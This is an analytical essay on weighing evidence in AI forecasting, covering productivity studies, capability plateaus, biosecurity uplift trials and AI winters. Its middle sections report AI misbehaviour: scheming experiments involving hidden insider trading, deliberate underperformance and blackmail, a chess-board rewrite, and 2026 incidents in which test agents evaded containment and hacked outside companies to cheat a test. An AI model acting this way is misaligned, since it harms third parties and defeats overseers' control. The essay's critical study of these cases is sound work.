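In July 2025 *The GenAI Divide*, from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, despite investments of $30–40 billion. It drew on a survey of 153 business leaders, 52 interviews and a review of more than 300 public AI projects.

The MIT report's definition of success was demanding. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no detectable effect on a company's profit-and-loss accounts. A tool that saves each employee an hour a week may be well worth its price without having a detectable effect on those accounts.

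The passage also counts pilots, whereas the headline figure counts organisations. If each pilot has a 5% chance of success, a company running four independent pilots has a 19% chance of at least one success, so only 81% of such companies would get nothing. The two figures agree only if most companies ran a single pilot or the successes were concentrated in a few companies.

The headline of Estrada's Fortune article, *MIT report* (2025), described "no measurable impact" as "failing". A day later, another Fortune article covered a less quotable finding from the same report: employees at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Any value employees created with their personal accounts would not have counted towards a pilot's success.

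In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton (2026) have since used much better data to study how AI affects output in software development. They analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms, and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that AI raised programmers' productivity, but firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more work back.

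Suppose a piece of software takes 50 hours to write, 20 to review and 30 for everything else. If AI halves the writing time but makes review take 50% longer, the total falls from 100 hours to 85. The programmer writes code twice as fast, but the company gets its software 15% sooner, which is a meaningful gain but much smaller than sales claims might suggest.

### The plateau of August 2025

On 12 August 2025, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Cal Newport wrote in The New Yorker that it was the latest product to suggest that progress in large language models "has stalled". He was more cautious at the end of *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, where he asked readers to consider a future in which AI "might not get much better than this" (quoted in onfocus, 2025). Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* said the release landed with "a wet thud", but acknowledged that GPT-5 scored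 better on benchmarks.

Part of the disappointment came from how OpenAI set up the product. ChatGPT now chose a model for each question, so users who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got a weak one. The researcher Ethan Mollick, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), noted that GPT-5 ranked first on one independent index at its high setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. OpenAI had also raised expectations far too high. Its previous best reasoning model, o3, had been available for only about four months, so a casual user could easily miss the improvement.

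Opinion soon swung back. Wiblin, a podcast host, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin also thinks that the evidence for acceleration is less decisive than it looks, and that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks.

By late 2026 the evidence suggested that AI progress had not plateaued. METR, which had measured the slowdown, spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists the qualifications. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, so even the lowest figure is an acceleration. The central estimate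 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central figure.

### The strongest sceptical case

The best argument for expecting slow change doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses "normal" for technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet, and contrasts this with the view of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

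Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new capability takes a long time to affect society. First, researchers develop a method. Companies then turn it into products, which is hard because a model that usually gets the right answer may still be too unreliable to sell. People must learn to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and infrastructure have to change, which often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are well known. Better models speed up the first stage far more than the last, so they expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

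The forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" is about deployment, and it is compatible with an ambitious forecast about capabilities. In a September 2025 newsletter guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them and a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. They mention Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions for 2026 were very accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society. The economic evidence has fitted their view so far. In May 2026, they discussed the writer Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

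The argument from slow adoption has a large gap when applied to forecasts of harm, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change their procedures. A forecaster therefore can't lower an estimate of AI-assisted cyberattacks on the grounds that offices are slow to adopt chatbots. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about misuse rests on a separate claim, that society can strengthen its defences enough to keep up.

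AI companies can also skip most of the path by using their own models in their research. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later, METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. This acceleration isn't a runaway process, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that obstacles outside the laboratory remain. But faster progress inside it leaves less time to prepare for misuse.

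The core of their thesis is also hard to test. They call it "almost tautological" for readers who share their view of cause and effect, and when people ask what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. Almost everyone agrees that technologies spread in stages and that this takes time. The dispute is about how long each stage will take with AI.

They did make one testable prediction, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. The ForecastBench results are consistent with this so far, but they don't cover teams.

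### From a dated finding to a general verdict

The result of METR's trial is easy to overstate. The trial found that early-2025 AI tools slowed 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well. Without the details about the projects and the programmers' experience, this becomes "AI slowed programmers". In the present tense it becomes "AI slows programmers", which is easily broadened to "AI doesn't improve productivity". Each version is easier to remember and repeat than the one before, but needs evidence that the trial didn't collect.

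It is harder to notice when a claim that a model didn't do something becomes a claim that it can't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that current methods will never manage some kind of task, and today's best model then fails a test of it. The failure was certain if the methods can never do the task, but today's model might have had an 80% chance of failing even if they eventually will. The failure is 1.25 times as likely in the first case, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 3.75:7, or from 30% to about 35%. A commentator who announces a fundamental limit has moved most of the way to 100% on the same evidence. Repeated failures by much stronger models, with no improvement between them, would justify a far larger change.

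Commentators also combine findings that measure different things. In September 2025, EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* cited both the reception of GPT-5, which is weak evidence about capability, and the 95% figure, which is weak evidence about deployment. Companies can struggle to profit from a technology that is improving quickly, so the 95% figure adds almost nothing to the case for a plateau.

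The same step can also produce hype. METR says many people took its time-horizon trend to cover all kinds of work, when the organisation meant only software tasks that a computer can score. Sceptics were right to object that the trend was weak evidence that general AI would arrive early, and METR wished it had stated the limits more clearly.

In May 2026, Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the announcement without going beyond their evidence. They pointed out that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't released the code or checked whether the agents had copied existing software. But they warned readers not to dismiss such demonstrations as puffery, because the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck.

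## Evidence about dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour

Claims about dangerous AI are harder to check than claims about programming tools, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has good reason to keep the details private, and nobody can run a full trial of an attack. Outsiders often judge such claims by what they already think of the company, so hype and counter-hype can distort the forecasts where errors would do the most harm.

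### How big a leap was Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software first, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. Some people suspected that the restriction was for publicity. One commentator, quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model for themselves.

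A few outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview, including the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the Institute's report, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The testers couldn't tell whether it could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview had reached a level in April that, on the trend since early 2025, was expected about seven months later. The 90% interval for that lead is 3 to 13 months, so a real jump is very likely, but its size is uncertain. One model above the trend also isn't enough to tell whether the trend itself has become steeper.

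Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch's index puts GPT-5.5 only about three months ahead of the trend. The review explains that the two models had looked equal because some testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence, because it also depends on the model's safeguards and on how quickly criminals change their methods.

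Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack. The index mostly measures the second. To assess the first, Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Such heavily checked software is a hard test, but the result suggests that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws.

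The rise in recorded flaws shows defenders finding weaknesses that they can then repair, but a forecaster could easily misread it as a rise in danger. It is unclear whether newer models are better at finding flaws, but even if they aren't, their attacks could succeed more often if they are better at exploiting the flaws they find. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model finds a usable flaw in 80% of its targets and turns 10% of those flaws into working attacks, so it succeeds against 8% of targets. A new model that is no better at finding flaws but exploits 50% of them succeeds against 40%, five times as many.

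In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replied to critics who thought an explainer video of his had been alarmist, and said he was "50/50" on the question. The evidence in Epoch's review supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws, but its claim about finding them remains unproven.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Biology experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most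 participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The ratio of the actual wait (under one year) to the predicted wait (at least five years) was below 0.2.

Going by their earlier answers, the experts should now have put the risk five times higher. Yet when the same institute asked 77 forecasters a similar question later in 2025, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The panel and the wording had changed, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Passing the test may also have seemed more significant before a machine had done it.

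The later survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, also asked for forecasts of the results of a laboratory trial run by the non-profit Active Site. Unlike the virology test, which measured what a model could answer, the trial measured what untrained people could do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group the work came from.

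Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five without it. Almost everyone had expected more, according to the medians Parry and colleagues collected.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Uplift (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

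The virologists came closest to the actual ratio, which is what an uplift forecast depends on, although a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. They look worst because they greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from AI, because so few people finished that the true ratio for the core tasks could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.24 and 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the models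 of mid-2025.

Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

After hearing the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size is reasonable after one trial of beginners, because the trial didn't cover people with more training and the models it used were already becoming outdated. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run it.

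Some people took the result as confirmation that hands-on skill, which nobody can learn from text, protects the public. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested that reading on the records of participants who had used AI. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method on paper before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded at the task. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so success in the practical work looks about twice as likely as before. The models that participants used had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models tested in the paper no longer made several of the same mistakes.

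The 41% is probably slightly too high, since people who made the right choices on paper may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that a new trial could find a large uplift, and the reanalysis does not prove that it would. But the reanalysis removes much of the support for treating the 2025 result as permanent. A week earlier, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also published by SecureBio, had warned biosecurity specialists against relying on inexperience as protection.

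Studies done entirely on computers find larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so newer AI can't explain the difference between 3.5 and 1.4. AI helped much more with answering questions than with doing experiments.

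The remaining trials are small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, with 15 teams and 30 experts, that found no significant uplift, and two laboratory pilots from 2025 with eight and ten participants. It also lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 produced an uplift of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 an uplift of 1.70. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly because the tasks range from written tests to supervised laboratory work.

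The review also distinguishes three kinds of user. A lone amateur gains information but still lacks skill and equipment. An organised group can pool skills and turn the same information into practical ability. A state programme may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement to a capable programme can matter more than a large one to an amateur. Nearly all the best evidence is about amateurs, so a forecast that applies their uplift to trained groups could be too high or too low.

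### Staged scheming and the language of apes

Tests of misbehaviour have to measure what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Researchers call a system "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They test for this by inventing situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one experiment, a model managing a share portfolio received an insider tip while under pressure to perform. It sometimes traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. In another, researchers told a model that its makers would not release it if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly, and its scores fell. In a third, a model that found evidence of an employee's affair used it for blackmail.

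*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers lived with their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and rarely asked how often a striking phrase would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

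Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in work on scheming. In a well-known story from OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 hired a worker online to get past a check designed to keep out bots, and deceived him by posing as a blind person. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't browse. Another study reported that models cheated at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, but the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may just have been bad moves. In a third study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers instructed them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

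The critics' sharpest objection is that the story used in a test can make ordinary behaviour look alarming. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between the two without alarming anyone. The same wavering is treated as evidence that AI resists human control when the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down. The researchers who designed the blackmail scenario acknowledged that it put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Such a study shows that a model can produce the behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour will occur elsewhere.

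Summerfield and colleagues say plainly that they aren't claiming scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models, so their criticism isn't counter-hype. They want control conditions, counts and clearer theories. Anyone who cites the paper as proof that scheming is a myth overstates its claims. The comparison with apes also has a limit. The apes' trainers wanted to know whether the animals really had language, so imitation would have disappointed them. The cause of the behaviour matters less to a forecaster of harm, because a model with access to a real email account can blackmail someone even if it is only playing the part of a blackmailer.

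### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked real systems while taking a hacking test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models had weaker safeguards than the company's released products. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

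The agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking for the answers to the test. Many of its 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on the outside company was arguably unauthorised, but the intrusion went ahead. The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores, because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test.

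OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The models had been told to break into a target, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

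Anthropic argues that this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The account partly supports this, since it describes no model pursuing a goal of its own. But in four of the six runs, an older model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, and the attack continued. In another, a model reasoned that the action would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that everything was simulated. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement but acknowledges that three incidents are too few to be sure.

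Headlines made the story more dramatic. The full headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) adds "on their own", but the models had reached the internet through an open connection, and Anthropic had instructed them to attack something. The Associated Press headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), was more accurate but still alarming.

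The timing of disclosures can also mislead forecasters. OpenAI's agents had been getting around its controls since May, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the company found them in July because it had started looking. Yet the public announcements came close together, which can look like a sudden outbreak. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate escape by an unreleased model only a day earlier, and Anthropic's report made three announcements in about ten days. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so public incident counts are probably too low. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The increase from July's three announcements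 reflects a change in what people count as an incident, and possibly little else.

These incidents answer some of the objections to the staged experiments. Critics had called the scenarios contrived because they gave a model a goal and blocked every legitimate way of reaching it. OpenAI's test did the same by accident, by setting tasks that may have had no solution. Summerfield and colleagues also compared a model to an actor, whose behaviour as a gangster on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home. Anthropic's models were in effect acting too, but some of the systems they were using were real, and so was the damage. Role-play is a good explanation of such behaviour, but a model playing a role can still do harm if it has access to real systems.

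The incidents don't confirm the stronger claims people have drawn from the experiments. OpenAI's agents acted strategically and broke rules, but they did it to pass a test the company had set. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task by unintended means. Neither company's account shows a model protecting itself or seeking power for its own sake. Both companies had weakened the usual safeguards and asked the models to hack, so the incidents are weak evidence of how an ordinary customer's assistant will behave.

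OpenAI's models broke into two technology companies that had their own security staff, which bears on the question the British testers had left open about Mythos Preview. These were a different company's models, and the break-ins took days and many cooperating agents, but forecasters can no longer assume that only neglected systems are at risk.

### What a score, an experiment and an incident can support

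A forecast of harm from misbehaving agents depends on four quantities: how many times people run agents, how often a run contains a temptation to misbehave, how often the agent then misbehaves, and how often safeguards fail to stop it. A staged experiment measures only the third. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 50% of staged trials and that people run such agents ten million times a year. Before safeguards, the expected number of cases a year is five if a similar temptation arises once in a million runs, and 5,000 if it arises once in a thousand.

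Reporting the 50% as the chance that an AI will betray its user assumes that every run contains the temptation, while dismissing the experiment as contrived assumes that none will. The break-ins show that the chance isn't zero, but not how often the temptation arises in ordinary use. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, during hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Applying that rate to a billion ordinary conversations would predict some 42,500 break-ins, which is absurd because ordinary users don't ask their assistant to attack a network. A real incident proves that every step can happen together, and gives a minimum for how often it has.

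A test score shows only that a system can do something under the conditions of the test. That is a long way from causing an epidemic, and the forecasters in the two biology surveys seem to have judged the gap inconsistently. The 2025 experts multiplied their risk estimate by five on the assumption that AI would match the best virologists on a written test. The later panel considered a future laboratory trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, which is much closer to the harm, but raised its estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The panels were different, but if evidence should count for more as it gets nearer to the harm, at least one of them misjudged the evidence. The small change after the actual trial suggests that the earlier panel had read too much into the test.

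## The AI winters as a guide to the present

When tests and incidents leave so much to judgement, people often turn to history. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall sharply after the field has failed to keep its promises. People usually count two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Many conclude that because AI researchers overpromised before, today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that view for the funder Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and the original texts of famous forecasts.

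### Promises and what became of them

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow AI pioneer. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the talk, including Simon's admission that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One could tell a letter O from a letter A, and another played a fair game of draughts. Confidently predicting a world chess champion within ten years on that evidence was hype, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, until 1997.

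| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is the best chess player (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
| Machines can do any work a person can (Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | Not by 2026 | At least 3.3 |
| A machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual work (the mathematician I. J. Good) | 1970 | About 1994 | Not by 2026 | At least 2.3 |
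| Intelligent computers that understand ordinary language (Japan's Fifth Generation project) | 1981 | 1991 | About 2022, if ChatGPT counts | About 4 |

Writers often date Simon's forecast about "any work" to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In context, Simon was describing what would be technically possible. He expected people to keep many jobs in which they had the greatest advantage over machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He therefore separated capability from deployment, but his capability forecast was still far too early.

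Some of the hype that people remember may never have happened. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald", which suggests careless reporting. Muehlhauser found that people still commonly cite the quote as evidence of early hype.

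In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating a small set of selected Russian sentences. When the Georgetown team tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the whole process was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation.

In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules. The historian Thomas Haigh tells their story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work at Stanford, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional. The best-known system, XCON, worked out how to assemble customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff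 to maintain its expert systems. It was still saving nearly $700,000 for each of them, but most companies couldn't develop the skills to use such systems effectively, and the market collapsed.

Japan's ten-year plan had meanwhile frightened other governments into spending more. In 1984, amid this boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned a meeting of AI researchers that, in the worst case, the American military's AI programme and the Japanese project would both fail, start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He called this unlikely. He said some colleagues called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening just as McDermott had described.

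### What the critics got right and wrong

The critics made forecasts too. In 1963 the American agencies that paid for translation research requested an expert committee, later known as ALPAC. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee found no shortage of human translators. About 500 were looking for work in Washington, and there were no requests for a full-time translator. Machine output was cheap to produce but took about twice as long to read, so each extra reader reduced the saving. With more than 20 readers, a human translation was cheaper.

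The committee concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that this was a fair judgement of the systems of 1966, and the committee was right to recommend tools that help human translators. But it considered only the needs of American scientists and officials reading Russian, and overlooked commerce. Hutchins also thinks the government had probably spent nearer $12–13 million than the $20 million the committee reported. The wider public took the report to mean that machine translation, which millions of people now use, was hopeless, and substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. The committee's chairman had asked for up to $3 million a year for research on computers and language, so he clearly didn't think the whole field was hopeless.

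In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. After two months of reading and correspondence, he found modest value in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain, but condemned the work meant to unite them, which he called "building robots" (*Lighthill Report*, 1973). His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows far faster than the size of the problem. A program with ten choices at each step faces 1,000 possible plans after three steps and 10 billion after ten.

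Lighthill was right that nobody would build a general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century, though some "able and respected scientists" had written to him in 1972 suggesting that one was possible in the 1980s. But he wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on speech recognition had been "wholly wasted". Computers now routinely recognise both handwriting and speech. He doubted that conversation with a computer could extend much beyond a table-top of toy blocks, because a large machine could barely manage that. The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle to the programs he studied, which searched through possibilities or relied on hand-written knowledge, but it was a weaker argument against programs that learn from huge numbers of examples.

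Lighthill predicted that the robot-building work would lose prestige and then funding. His own report helped to bring that about, as the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. His independence is also in doubt, since the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites the historian Jon Agar's finding that the Council gave him a strong steer about what to conclude. John McCarthy, who had a stake as a founder of the field, complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill cited no specific papers. The Council's steer makes the report weaker evidence that an impartial outsider would have reached the same verdict, though Lighthill's criticisms may still be right.

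In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He argued that people rely on context and intuition that programs following explicit rules lacked. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers barely answered it and often misrepresented it. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Today's neural networks, which learn patterns from data, run on digital computers, so his claim was wrong as worded, though it held up for the methods he had in mind.

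In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, one in which no single component has an easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well, though ordinary computers turned out to be able to simulate one. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, made a weaker sceptical argument the same year. He claimed that a famous theorem of logic ruled out machine intelligence, without explaining why it didn't rule out human intelligence too. The slow progress in AI that followed doesn't make his argument any stronger.

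Researchers had built simple neural networks by the 1960s. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what the simplest kinds could do. A standard example is that no single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. Such a unit multiplies the inputs by weights a and b and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. Adding a layer of units between input and output solves the problem, and modern networks have many layers.

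The proofs were correct, but their effect is disputed. A standard textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, says that funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing" as a result. But pessimism had begun earlier. Shannon wrote in 1963 that he didn't expect spectacular results from the approach for a decade or two, partly because the largest simulated networks had a few thousand neurons and the brain has billions. The leaders of the main laboratories also preferred hand-written rules. The book probably sped up a decline that was already likely. By 1983 a leading textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, because no attempt had met "with any degree of success". Those attempts had used small networks, and nobody could yet test large ones.

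### Did hype cause the winters?

In the usual account of AI winters, hype raises expectations, disappointment follows, and funders leave. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a group led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that all hype bubbles eventually burst and that in AI this has led to winters.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes that AI had a winter in the 1970s. By his count, membership of the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst of the winter. Funding at the leading American laboratories did come under pressure, partly because a 1973 law stopped the military's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. Congress passed the law because of worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War,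 a concern unrelated to hype about AI. Haigh also writes that Lighthill's report was meant to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh, and he doubts that it caused a collapse abroad.

Membership figures measure interest, and the field could have grown while a few famous laboratories lost funding. Historians who write about those laboratories will see a winter where Haigh sees growth. Even insiders disagree about the period. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes".

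Haigh blames hype for the slump that began in the late 1980s, though he notes that budget cuts contributed. His comparison of expert systems with database software suggests that hype alone wasn't enough to cause it. Database software also began with bold and disputed ideas, and start-ups sold it in much the same way. It became standard because customers could keep it running, while most buyers of expert systems couldn't maintain theirs.

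### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to measure the optimists' record. They started with a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950 and kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range and the median answer of any poll. Thirty-four of them (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough away that the researcher may have retired before anyone can check. They also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

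Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong regrouped the data.

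| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
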